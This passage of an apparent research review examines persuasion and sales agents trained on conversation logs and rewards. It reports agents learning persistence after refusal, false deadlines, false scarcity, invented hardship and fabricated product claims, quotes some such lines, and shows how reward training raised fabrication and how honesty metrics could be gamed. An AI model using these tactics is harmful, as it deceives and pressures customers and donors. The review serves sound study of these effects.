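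An agent trained this way would probably persist after a user refused. A donation can't be less than zero, so stopping earns nothing and continuing can't earn less. If one in 20 such users later gave $1, continuing would be worth five cents on average. The reward includes no penalty for annoying the other 19, whereas CHAI's reward penalised a rejection.

The rules for collecting the human transcripts also encouraged persistence. Wang and colleagues required at least ten turns from each speaker, so a persuader who was refused on the fourth turn had to keep talking for at least six more. Some may have changed the subject, but others must have kept asking. An agent trained on these conversations has few examples of a persuader who accepts a refusal and ends the conversation.

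Value learning could still produce a gentler agent than imitating only successful conversations does. Hong and colleagues suggest that the imitating agents were too optimistic because they had seen only conversations that ended well. If an appeal to guilt works in one conversation and fails in nine, filtering for successes leaves only the one, whereas ILQL learns from all ten. ILQL would still favour guilt if it brought in more money than the alternatives.

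Hong and colleagues found the prompted agents too passive and treated giving up early as a failure. When a user said they were sceptical of charities, one of these agents, GPT-3.5 with a choice of strategies, said that it understood and left the matter open in case they ever reconsidered. Yet people gave this agent $0.51 on average, only six cents less than they gave the ILQL agent. With donors simulated by GPT-3.5, half of them unfriendly or sceptical, the gap was 45 cents. Persistence may therefore have raised donations from the simulated donors, but the study provides no good evidence that it did so with people.

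### Scoring plans instead of words

Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025), in *Planning without Search*, applied learned values to the agent's plans instead of its words. A large model such as GPT-4 first generates a strategy, such as appealing to the charity's credibility. A small separate network then estimates how likely various outcomes are if the agent follows that strategy. In the paper's illustration, a credibility appeal has a 40% chance of reassuring the user and a 30% chance of seeming too vague to trust. GPT-4 receives these estimates and can revise its plan before it replies.

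A version of implicit Q-learning trains the network on recorded conversations. The network learns the chance of reaching each of many possible later states of the conversation, rather than a single reward. The recordings again come from a language model playing the agent, so they contain its strategies and not those of human persuaders. The large model needs no further training, so the method can be used with commercial models whose weights are private.

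Stating each strategy in words could make pressure easier to detect, because a researcher could count how often the agent planned to use guilt or urgency. A designer could also use the network to estimate how likely the user was to feel pushed, if the recorded conversations showed such reactions. False claims would be harder to catch this way, because the network receives the plan to appeal to credibility but not the sentence GPT-4 then writes. It therefore gives the same score whether the agent cites the charity's real record or makes one up.

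## Rewards for persuasion and penalties for deception (2025)

Of three experiments from 2025, one rewarded agents for changing people's opinions, one for bargaining well, and one for leaving a listener with accurate beliefs. None of the agents learned from transcripts of human persuaders. Language models did all the persuading in the training conversations, and only the first experiment had human listeners.

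### Choosing the most persuasive reply

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 76,977 UK adults. In the main condition, a person discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to persuade them of a set position. The person rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

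The first study produced the logs. The researchers used 56,283 of its conversations to train a reward model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that read a conversation up to a given point and predicted how much the person's opinion would change. In the later studies, the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction:

reply = the aᵢ with the highest Q̂(h, aᵢ), for a₁, …, a₁₂ written by the language model

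Here h is the conversation so far and Q̂ is the reward model's prediction. The method selects among replies from an unchanged language model, as CHAI does, and takes only a single step of improvement, like the Monte Carlo method in *LMRL Gym*. Each prediction is based on the assumption that an ordinary persuader will write the remaining replies, although the reward model will select those too.

The reward has more influence when there are more candidates. A reply that the language model writes one time in ten would appear among 12 candidates 72% of the time, and among CHAI's five 41% of the time.

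These logs also have less of the hidden confounding that makes a useless sales tactic look profitable, because the AI persuaders could react only to text and the researchers randomly chose the model and its strategy for each conversation.

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of two of Meta's open Llama models by an average of 2.32 percentage points. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models their developers had already trained extensively, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the average gain was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less to choose from.

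The team also tried filtered fine-tuning, training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

### What happened to accuracy

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the persuaders' messages, and a version of it with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. The table lists the different causes of persuasion separately, with all figures given as changes in percentage points.

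| What changed | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model chose the replies (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Filtered fine-tuning (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Prompt to use information | +2.29, all models | −16, GPT-4o of March 2025 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Prompt to fabricate information (largest Llama) | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

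The first two rows are the most useful for comparing rewards with imitation. Both methods drew on conversations from the first study, but the reward model made the Llama models more persuasive and less accurate, while imitation made them more accurate and hardly more persuasive. Imitation may have improved small models' accuracy because the successful conversations came disproportionately from larger models, which were more accurate than small ones given the same training. The reward model scored only predicted changes of opinion, not accuracy.

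Reward training reduced accuracy much less than one of the prompts did. Each persuader received one of eight prompts at random, and the most persuasive was an instruction to present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a prompt that only said to be as persuasive as possible. But it also made several models less accurate. With this prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With the other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose from about two to more than nine.

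The newer GPT-4o was trained differently from the older one, and the researchers could not inspect that training. The fourth row therefore shows that further training can make a model both more persuasive and less accurate, but it does not show which reward caused the change.

Prompts that produced more claims per conversation also tended to be more persuasive, with a gain of 0.30 points per extra claim. The prompts also changed tone and structure, among other things, so this gain can't be attributed to the extra claims alone. If the same rate applied to the reward model, which added 1.15 claims per conversation in the Llama models, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The reward model probably also selected for something else, which can't be identified from the claim counts.

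### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues find more evidence that the false claims were a by-product of making so many claims than that they increased persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. Experimental conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

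The fabrication test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. An increase that small might not have produced a visible effect on persuasion, even if false claims were much more persuasive than true ones. The comparison across conditions is better evidence, though it relies on differences that the researchers did not set directly.

If false claims persuade no better than true ones, the break-even penalty for them is close to zero, and a light penalty should be enough to steer an agent towards true claims. The study didn't test this. A penalty would also need a fact-checker that could distinguish true claims from false ones. The study's fact-checker had a correlation of 0.84 with two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages. All of those messages came from the older GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't cover replies chosen by the reward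 model. However, no persuader had been trained to satisfy the fact-checker.

The researchers tested a prompt for telling stories from personal experience, which a language model does not have, but they report no separate count of invented experiences. They also report no counts of guilt, urgency or flattery, so the reward's effect on these three tactics is unmeasured.

A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion. AI systems have become more persuasive since these experiments, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that they now beat skilled human persuaders in written conversation.

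### False deadlines without any transcripts

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 20 items and their prices from the Craigslist dataset and had language models play both buyer and seller. The models were GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The study used no human conversations for training and had no human participants.

The training changed only the buyer's displayed emotions. At each turn, a table of probabilities selected one of seven emotions, such as anger or sadness, and the program told the buyer model that it felt that way. The researchers started with 20 random versions of this table, tested each in simulated negotiations, and combined and altered the best ones to make the next generation. After five generations they kept the version with the highest payoff:

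R = α · b / (1 + log e) if the two sides agree, and 0 otherwise

Here b is the buyer's saving as a share of the gap between the seller's asking price and cost, e is the number of turns, and α is a constant. The payoff contains no term for honesty. It favours quick deals, so for the same saving, an agreement after 12 turns earns about a fifth less than one after six.

Buyers with evolved emotions saved more than buyers with a fixed emotion or none, whichever models played the two sides. But the tactics that Long and colleagues describe as manipulative and deceptive came from the sellers. One seller wrote, "If you cannot commit within the next 5 rounds, the price will increase." Others offered a special price for an immediate decision, or made false claims about the item's condition or the demand for it.

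The seller's threat to raise its price was false as well as urgent. The prompt printed in the paper allowed a seller to keep its last price or lower it, but never to raise it.

Long and colleagues kept the sellers fixed as a control and evolved only the buyers' emotions, which contradicts their claim that the sellers learned these tactics through the optimisation. The sellers' prompt told them to get the highest possible price and promised a commission of 10% of the profit. The false deadlines most likely came from an ordinary pretrained model given that instruction. The evolved buyers may have provoked more of them, but Long and colleagues don't count the tactics or report how often sellers used them on the other buyers.

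The printed conversations show deception by buyers too. One buyer had a target price of $108 for a chandelier listed at $120. It offered $60 as all it could afford, said at $85 that it would have to skip meals that month, and finally paid $100. The claims about its budget were false, and the line about meals pressures the seller through guilt. These lines can't be attributed to the payoff either, because the buyer was prompted to use emotional tactics and the paper does not identify which of the printed buyers had evolved emotions. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' grocery bargainers are better evidence of the payoff's effect, because GPT-5.2 scored their honesty before and after training.

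*EvoEmo* shows that language models can make false claims about deadlines, demand and hardship without any training on bargaining transcripts. If an agent trained on human sales calls made the same claims, that alone would not show that it had learned them from the sellers.

### Measuring what the listener ends up believing

Abdulhai and colleagues tried to reward honesty directly, which requires a number for how misleading a conversation was. Their measure, belief misalignment, compares the listener's errors at the end of a conversation with those at the start:

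R = (1/n) · ( ‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁ )

The list φ records the facts, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The lists b₀ and bₙ record what the listener believes before the agent's first message and after its last, and n is the number of messages the agent sends. Each term in double bars is the number of beliefs that differ from the facts. A positive result means the listener ended up with more false beliefs, and a negative one means fewer.

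In a worked example from the paper, an honest seller describes a house to a buyer who begins by assuming that it has everything.

| | Big | Garage | Quiet area | Basement | Backyard | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | yes | no | yes | no | yes | |
| Buyer at the start | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| First update | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Second update | yes | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
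| Third update | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 0 |

The buyer goes from two false beliefs to none over three updates, so the score is (0 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. (The printed conversation has only two messages from the seller, which would make the score −1.) If a dishonest seller sent four messages and took a buyer from one false belief to three, the score would be (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5.

A language model supplies the buyer's beliefs, and the table shows some of its mistakes. The seller's first message did not mention a backyard, yet the model recorded that the buyer no longer believed there was one. The same message described the neighbourhood as very quiet, and the buyer replied that they would prefer one that wasn't. By the second update, the model recorded that the buyer believed the area was noisy, perhaps because it treated the buyer's preference as a belief.

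The formula has two weaknesses. It does not count a false belief that the buyer held from the start and the seller never corrected, although some philosophers would consider that silence deception. The score also falls as the conversation gets longer. A seller who plants two false beliefs scores 0.5 over four messages and 0.2 over ten, although the buyer is equally misled.

Even so, belief misalignment correlated fairly well with human ratings. Twenty annotators rated how deceptive 60 conversations were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with a measure of how much the listener's beliefs changed in any direction, and 0.67 with a judge model's count of deceptive messages. With only 60 conversations, each correlation could be off by about 0.1, so belief misalignment may not be the best of these measures.

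### How often ordinary models misled the listener

The researchers tested eight language models on four tasks: persuading someone to view a house, giving nutrition advice, appealing for a charity, and dividing books, hats and balls. The charity setting comes from Wang and colleagues and the division setting from Lewis and colleagues, but language models wrote all the conversations.

The abstract reports deception in about 26% of turns under apparently harmless prompts. This matches the average of the judge model's yes-or-no verdicts on individual messages across the four tasks: 36% for the house, 12% for nutrition, 17% for the charity and 40% for dividing the items. The judge model classified each message by whether it was intended to deceive, so the 26% relies on guesses about intent, which belief misalignment was designed to avoid.

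The models averaged 0.41 on belief misalignment. Abdulhai and colleagues rescale these scores to between 0 and 1 without giving the formula, so 0.41 is hard to interpret. Raw scores in the house task mostly lie between −1 and 0.5. If the rescaling is linear over that range, a seller who leaves the buyer as well informed as before gets about 0.67. If it is linear over the whole possible range, that seller gets 0.5. In both cases, 0.41 would mean that the average listener finished with fewer false beliefs. Readers can still use the scores to rank agents, but not as rates of deception.

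Training for general helpfulness had mixed effects. In the house task, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.20 after pretraining alone and 0.67 after the further training that turns it into an assistant. On nutrition, the same training lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.33. Telling models to be honest did not reliably help either. In the house task, it lowered the score of Google's Gemma 2 from 0.40 to 0.33 but raised the Llama assistant's from 0.68 to 0.75.

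### Training a seller to inform the buyer

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama to sell house viewings. They began with supervised fine-tuning on conversations written by language models. Next they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an online method that adjusts the agent's word probabilities in small steps. They also tried REINFORCE, a simpler method of the same kind, and KTO, which learns from examples marked as good or bad.

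| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, pretraining only | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B, assistant version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on all conversations | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarded for the task | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarded for low misalignment | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, rewarded for both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
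| REINFORCE, rewarded for low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, rewarded for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The headline 77.6% reduction in deception compares the PPO seller's score of 0.11 with the assistant version's 0.49. The reduction is 70% when measured against the fine-tuned model, a fairer baseline because it had already learned the task. Both percentages depend on where the rescaling puts zero, so they don't show how much less often the seller misled buyers.

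The task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, although Abdulhai and colleagues say that performance did not suffer significantly. Honesty may not explain the whole loss, because the KTO seller rewarded only for the task also scored 0.40. The reinforcement learning seems to have damaged selling ability whatever it rewarded.

The three KTO sellers give the clearest comparison of rewards because they share a training method. Rewarding low misalignment instead of task success reduced the misalignment score from 0.44 to 0.28 and left the task reward almost unchanged. Rewarding both gave nearly the same result. The change of reward therefore probably made the seller more informative by this measure.

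The researchers describe a reward that combines task success with a penalty for deception, but the PPO seller in the table was rewarded only for low misalignment. Sales did not increase its reward, so its reward gave it no incentive to mislead buyers. The best PPO result therefore does not show how a penalty for deception competes with a reward for sales. A company would want to keep the sales reward and subtract a penalty. The KTO seller with both rewards comes closest to this case, but the paper gives no results for different penalty sizes.

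Filtered fine-tuning may be the most practical result for someone who has only transcripts. It cut misalignment to 0.25, lower than that of any KTO seller, without reducing task reward or requiring new conversations. The paper does not state how the researchers chose which conversations to keep. If they kept those with low misalignment, the same filter could work on recorded human sales conversations, provided somebody knew the facts about each item.

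### Who checked the trained seller

The researchers evaluated the trained sellers on conversations outside the training set, with the same measure they had used as the reward. A language model again inferred the buyer's beliefs. The 20 annotators had helped validate the measure, but the paper reports no human ratings of the trained sellers. It also doesn't report their scores on the other four measures, although a judge could have applied those to the same conversations.

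The measure agreed with human ratings before training, but it may not agree afterwards. The 60 rated conversations came from models that had not been trained to lower the score. PPO then rewarded anything that lowered it, which could include phrases that helped the listener model record the right answer without informing a human buyer. Longer conversations could also lower the score when the seller still left the buyer with more errors than before.

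The design limits how far this could go, because five yes-or-no facts are harder to fudge than a general honesty rating. The easiest way to make a listener model record that the house is small is to say so. Some of the improvement is therefore likely to be real. But the score covers only those five facts. A false claim about the roof or a rival buyer would not affect it, and neither would guilt or flattery, so training does not discourage these tactics, just as it does not discourage wordings that a detector always misses.

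A human test would be inexpensive. People could read the trained seller's conversations without seeing the facts, answer the five questions about the house, and say whether they felt pushed. The gap between 0.49 and 0.11 is about twice the spread between conversations, so 60 conversations would be enough to show a reduction of roughly that size in how much people are misled.

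## Sales, courtroom and evacuation agents (2025 to 2026)

Several recent systems learn from recordings of people at work. One learns only which style of persuasion to use, and another learns only when to end a call. Two sales agents, one for websites and one for car telesales, learn their wording from logs, and their developers counted the agents' false claims.

### Picking a style of persuasion

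*DiPS* learns only which style of persuasion to use, and a language model writes the sentences. In a simulated wildfire, an operator phones residents who have reasons to stay. Bob is working from home and doesn't want to be interrupted, and Ross is stranded on the road in a van full of elderly passengers. In the original recordings, participants played the operator, and experimenters played the residents by selecting recorded lines. The researchers turned these dialogues into operator personas, such as empathetic or directive, each with its own examples of operators' lines.

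At each turn, the program estimates a Q-value for every persona from the resident's recent messages and uses the persona with the highest value. The reward is 1 if the resident agrees to leave and 0 otherwise.

Every turn of a recorded dialogue carries that resident's persona label. The logs therefore contain no examples of an operator changing persona mid-conversation or trying Bob's persona on Ross. Implicit Q-learning avoids scoring unrecorded choices during training, but the finished agent compares all the personas at every turn and can switch between them in ways no operator tried. It has to rely on the network to match the new resident to a similar recorded one.

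The table gives the share of residents who agreed to leave in three tests. The alternatives were a language model with no examples and one that could use examples from all the dialogues.

| Operator | First simulation | People playing residents | Revised simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiPS | 63% | 79% | 92% |
| Model with no examples | 81% | 74% | 88% |
| Model with examples from all dialogues | 78% | 68% | 78% |

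The averages for human players give each of nine residents equal weight, although some residents appeared in 15 conversations per method and others in two. In total, DiPS succeeded in 44 of its 54 conversations with human players and the model with no examples succeeded in 42 of 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Before the last test, the researchers gave the simulated residents firmer conditions for leaving and gave DiPS descriptions of residents' concerns. Without those descriptions, DiPS fell to 80%, below the 88% scored by the model with no examples, so part of its lead came from better information. The learned choice of persona probably helped too, because picking one at random each turn gave 69% to 78%.

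The researchers recorded whether residents agreed and how coherent they found the conversation, but did not measure the effect on honesty or pressure. Counting empty promises would be more informative than counting urgent lines, since an approaching fire is a good reason to hurry. Human operators in the earlier recordings got Ross to agree 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the three automated operators combined. The language models often wrote plausible replies without committing to anything concrete, such as sending a vehicle. Rewarding agreement alone would favour promising Ross a van whether or not one was available.

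*Reward-on-the-Line* (2025) also learns offline from logs which type of move to make, and was tested on Supreme Court records and the Craigslist haggling dialogues. Like the plan-scoring network of Hong, Dragan and Levine, it scores only the type of move, so it does not distinguish true claims from invented ones.

### Learning when to end a call

Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, trained an agent that never speaks to the customer. It reads the transcript of a live call and either decides whether to continue or hang up, or advises the salesperson on that choice. The data are 11,627 calls from one month, in which 79 salespeople working for a European telecommunications firm offered its mobile customers a new electricity supplier. Only 5.5% of the calls ended in a sale. Failed calls lasted 169 seconds on average, and successful calls lasted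 630 seconds.

Offline learning is much easier here than in the earlier examples, because an agent that only waits or quits doesn't change what anyone says. The call continues as recorded until the agent quits and ends it, so each recording gives the result of every possible quitting time, with no need to guess at unrecorded replies.

The reward for quitting a call at time τ is

R(τ) = S(τ) − c · τ

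where S(τ) is 1 if the agent let the call run to a sale and 0 otherwise, and c is the cost of a second of the salesperson's time. Manzoor and colleagues set c to the number of sales that a second of calling produces on average. With a 5.5% success rate and an average call of 195 seconds, that is about 0.00028 of a sale. Even the longest successful call, at 3,094 seconds, cost only about 0.87 of a sale, so every sale was worth the time. The best policy in hindsight is simply to stay on the calls that sold and quit the others at the first opportunity.

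The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reproduce those calculated hindsight decisions, rather than the salespeople's own, from the transcript so far. The model outputs a probability of quitting, and the researchers chose the cut-offs that earned the highest reward on a separate set of calls.

By a rough calculation, the agent should quit a call after 60 seconds only if the chance of a sale is below about 3.5%. At that point, an average failed call has 109 seconds left, and that time is worth about 0.03 of a sale. An average successful call has 570 seconds left, worth about 0.16 of a sale, but it produces one full sale.

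Manzoor and colleagues tested the agent by replaying 2,438 other recorded calls. When it could quit after 60 or 90 seconds, it saved 46 of 128 hours and lost 4 of 132 sales (two, according to the paper's introduction). If the salespeople used the saved time for new calls with the same success rate, they would make about 175 sales, or 33% more. An agent that could also quit after 30 seconds saved 69 hours, or 54%, and raised expected sales by 37%.

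The abstract describes the 54% as a cut in time spent on failed calls that preserves nearly all sales, but the detailed results give it as a cut in all calling time. The claim about sales also looks doubtful for this faster agent. By the paper's formula, 69 hours of new calls would add about 70 sales, so a total gain of 37% would mean that the agent kept only about 110 of the original 132 sales.

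### Whether quitting early reduces pressure

The agent would shorten unwanted calls to customers who were never going to buy. The phrase that best predicted a salesperson's decision to end a call was "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"), which customers rarely said early on. Salespeople tended to wait for it, while the agent responded to subtler signs, such as having reached the wrong person. The reward also usefully penalizes each extra minute, whereas the reward for Save the Children appeals did not penalize persistence.

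However, that price reflects the seller's time, not the customer's discomfort. If salespeople spend the saved time on new calls, they spend the same total time calling and interrupt more people. At 195 seconds a call, the 46 hours would allow about 850 new calls, and the 69 hours about 1,270, on top of the original 2,438.

The agent may also do the least for customers most exposed to pressure. A customer who objects but usually gives in looks like a good prospect, so the agent would keep the salesperson on the line, and it can't influence what the salesperson then says. The firm expected that shorter calls to unlikely buyers might improve customer satisfaction, but the replays couldn't test this, or whether the policy reduces pressure, because no customer experienced a shortened call.

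### A website sales agent

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports by far the largest experiment with a sales agent trained on logs. The agent, Javo, chats with visitors to shopping, travel and service websites. Tannenbaum, the paper's only author, runs the company that operates Javo. He claims no registration of the study, independent statistical review or outside ethics approval, so the company is the only source for the results.

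Javo is built on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B and uses data from 4.6 million commercial conversations. Supervised fine-tuning first trained it to write the seller's next message. The second stage used 190,000 pairs of seller messages, each pair taken from similar points in different conversations. The preferred message came before progress, such as a stated intention to buy, a booking or a sales lead, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. A third set of 34,000 examples taught the model not to invent discounts or product claims, to say it is an AI when asked, and to hand the customer to a person on request.

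The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs without estimating Q-values. Its loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( κ · [ log( π(y⁺|h) / π₀(y⁺|h) ) − log( π(y⁻|h) / π₀(y⁻|h) ) ] )

h is the conversation so far, y⁺ is the preferred message and y⁻ is the other one. π is the model in training, π₀ is the fine-tuned model it started from, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more likely relative to y⁻ than it was under π₀. A smaller κ allows larger changes from π₀.

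This can amplify a tactic as strongly as a high β does in ILQL. Suppose one kind of message wins a share w of its comparisons with another kind. At the lowest possible loss, training multiplies the first kind's original odds against the second by (w / (1 − w))^(1/κ). If false urgency started at 10% of replies and won 60% of its comparisons with honest replies, a κ of 0.1 would raise it to about 86%. Tannenbaum doesn't give Javo's κ, but 0.1 is a common choice. Real training usually stops short of this limit.

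Each pair also compares messages to two different customers, so a tactic could look effective only because sellers used it on eager customers. The paper doesn't describe how closely the pairs were matched, so it's unclear how much this biased Javo. The signs of progress that defined the preferred messages also didn't include later costs such as returns.

### What the preference pairs changed

Tests of partly trained versions give the clearest evidence about the training. The sales score in the table, from 0 to 10, comes from conversations with a simulated customer. The policy score is the percentage of customer-service tasks that the model completed while following a store's rules.

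| Version | Sales score | Policy score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 5.73 | 65 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.51 | 70 |
| All training except the constraint examples | 7.13 | 58 |
| Javo, with all training | 7.01 | 73 |

Imitating the sellers improved both scores. Adding the preference pairs raised the sales score further but lowered the policy score by 12 points, leaving it below the untrained model's. The constraint examples then raised the policy score above its level after imitation, but lowered the sales score by 0.12 points. That drop could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for Javo's sales score runs from 6.87 to 7.15.

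The loss of discipline seems to come from rewarding progress, not from imitating the transcripts, and it seems easy to repair with the right examples. But breaking a store's rules is different from misleading a customer. Tannenbaum reports no audit of the version without constraints, so its rates of false urgency and unsupported claims are unknown.

### The field trial

From May to September 2026, the company randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, to a similar agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or to no agent. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got the site's usual human chat staff. The two agents had the same interface, product data and output filter, and both introduced themselves as AI. About 8% of visitors wrote to them.

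Among those who did, Javo's rate of purchases, bookings and sales leads was 21.6% higher in relative terms than the GPT-5.2 agent's (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.3%). Compared with no agent, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0%.

Across all visitors, including the 92% who never wrote a message, Javo supposedly earned 16.9% more per visitor than the GPT-5.2 agent. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures. When planning the trial, Tannenbaum assumed that 8% of visitors would chat, that 8% of those would buy, and that 2.2% of all visitors would buy. Chatters would then make up about 29% of buyers, and a 21.6% increase in their purchases would raise total purchases by only about 6%. Larger orders might account for some of the gap. The figures also imply that websites earned about 6% less with the GPT-5.2 agent than with no agent (1.100 / 1.169 = 0.94), which the paper doesn't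 discuss. This estimate is only approximate because the comparisons pool the sites separately.

Javo's success rate was 11.26%, compared with 11.20% for human staff, and the interval for the relative difference ran from −5.0% to +6.0%. The plan counted Javo as no worse than people if the lower end of the interval stayed above −10%, but the results use −7%. Javo passes either test. Registration would have exposed this change, which is missing from the paper's list of departures from its plan. That list refers to a "Registered Plan", although the paper elsewhere claims no registration.

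Returns, cancellations and complaints were all slightly lower with Javo than with no agent. For example, customers returned 4.0% of orders with Javo and 4.1% without it. A large increase in regretted purchases would show up in these rates, but a small one would not, because the rates cover all orders and most customers never spoke to Javo. The plan was to count refunds up to 30 October, but the paper is dated October 2026, so some late refunds may be missing.

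### What the auditors counted

Human auditors read 2,000 conversations from each automated agent, along with any others that a complaint or an automatic monitor had flagged. They didn't know which agent had written what. An unsupported claim was a statement about products, prices, delivery or policy that the site's data did not back up that day. Prohibited pressure meant false scarcity (such as "Only 2 rooms left" when 14 were available), false urgency or invented popularity.

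| Share of agent messages | Javo | GPT-5.2 agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported claims | 0.15% | 0.56% |
| Prohibited pressure | 0.01% | 0.05% |

The pressure rates probably represent only a few messages. The median conversation had eight messages with Javo and six with the GPT-5.2 agent. If the agents wrote half of them, Javo sent roughly 8,000 messages and GPT-5.2 roughly 6,000, across 2,000 conversations each. The rates then correspond to about one case of pressure for Javo and three for GPT-5.2, too few to tell whether the agents differ. By the same estimate, Javo made about 12 unsupported claims and GPT-5.2 about 34, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

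Neither rate shows what Javo learned from the transcripts, because the company instructed both agents not to use these tactics and filtered their messages before customers saw them. Javo had also trained on constraint examples, which forbade unsupported claims. The low rates are useful evidence that a heavily constrained sales agent can sell without much detectable lying. To find out what Javo learned from the transcripts and preference pairs, auditors would have to read unfiltered messages from the version trained without constraint examples.

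The auditors also labelled pressure after refusal, such as a third offer after a customer says "no thanks, just browsing". A reward for progress seems more likely to encourage this than any other tactic, because pressure doesn't require a false statement that a filter could check. The paper gives no separate rate for it. The auditors read 1,000 conversations with human staff as well, but there are no published rates for those, so we can't tell whether Javo pressured customers more or less than the staff did.

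### Who the sellers were

*Selling in the Wild* does not say who wrote the seller's side of its 4.6 million conversations. It says they come from a collection that Aiso assembled and Tannenbaum had used in earlier papers. In *Answer-Reconstruction Search Density* (2026), he describes that collection as "commercially relevant human-LLM conversations". *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) describes its commercial data the same way, and *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) labels the two speakers as user and assistant.

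Some or all of the sellers that Javo imitated may therefore have been AI assistants. This is an inference, since the earlier papers used at most a few thousand records and the larger collection may include other material. If it is right, Javo's training shows little about what an agent learns from human salespeople. The preferred messages would be those of assistants whose customers bought, and any flattery or pressure in them would have come from the assistants' own training.

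### Car telesales before and after reward training

The human origin of the data is clearer in *IB-RL*, where Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents on about 50,000 transcripts of real Chinese sales calls for an automotive platform. The salesperson tries to get a potential car buyer to accept a contact request on WeChat, a messaging app.

After this imitation stage, the agents practised on simulated customers, so the reinforcement learning was online. The researchers trained the customer model alongside the seller to keep the seller from exploiting one fixed customer. They rewarded the customer model for realistic behaviour and the seller mainly for the outcome of the call. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, provided the scores for both rewards.

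They tested agents with about 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on 500 new customer profiles played by GPT-5.5. Each agent called every customer three times. Success in the table means at least one call ended with the customer adding the contact.

| Agent | Success | Fabrication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, fine-tuned on real calls | 4.8% | 10.3% |
| 4B, then practised on a fixed Qwen customer | 37.2% | 9.7% |
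| 4B, then practised on DeepSeek | 22.4% | 25.5% |
| 4B, then trained with IB-RL | 53.4% | 28.6% |
| 9B, fine-tuned on real calls | 62.8% | 2.5% |
| 9B, then practised on a fixed Qwen customer | 78.8% | 13.5% |
| 9B, then practised on DeepSeek | 84.6% | 9.9% |
| 9B, then practised on three fixed models | 64.2% | 8.5% |
| 9B, then trained with IB-RL | 89.6% | 8.5% |

Reward training raised fabrication in six of the seven cases, and IB-RL roughly tripled the rate at both model sizes. Agents of the same size all started from the same model, trained to imitate the same calls, so the increase came from the later reward training and not from the transcripts. Fabrication rose despite an instruction in the training prompt for the seller to avoid unsupported claims. Longer calls may explain part of the increase, because an agent that keeps customers talking has more chances to say something false.

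Agents could succeed without the extra fabrication. The 9B agent that practised on three fixed models hardly improved its success rate, yet its fabrication rate more than tripled. The 4B agent that practised on the Qwen customer became far more successful without fabricating more. GLM-5.2, a much larger model that received only instructions, succeeded with 85.4% of customers and fabricated with 3.8% of them. The researchers did not try a reward with a separate penalty for fabrication, so they can't say how much the penalty would have reduced success.

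### What counted as fabrication

GPT-5.5 checked the sellers' claims against the information the sellers had about the car and the customer. The fabrication rates appear to be based on a deliberately narrow label in the audit instructions. It applies only when the seller states something about the car that contradicts a recorded fact, such as its price, mileage or accident history, and GPT-5.5 must quote both the claim and the fact.

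If the record doesn't cover a question, the seller can invent an answer without being labeled deceptive. CHAI's invented iPhone history would not be labeled, for example. The judge is also told to exempt exaggeration, incomplete answers and repeated pushes, and not to "misjudge normal sales pushes as deception". A false deadline would count only if it contradicted a recorded fact about the car. The rates therefore can't be compared with Javo's, which count any unsupported product claim and are calculated per message. They also don't measure how often a listener ended up with a false belief, which Abdulhai and colleagues tried to do.

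The positive results of an audit this narrow are hard to dispute, since each one comes with a written contradiction. But training could have increased invented details, exaggeration and pressure by any amount without changing the published figures.

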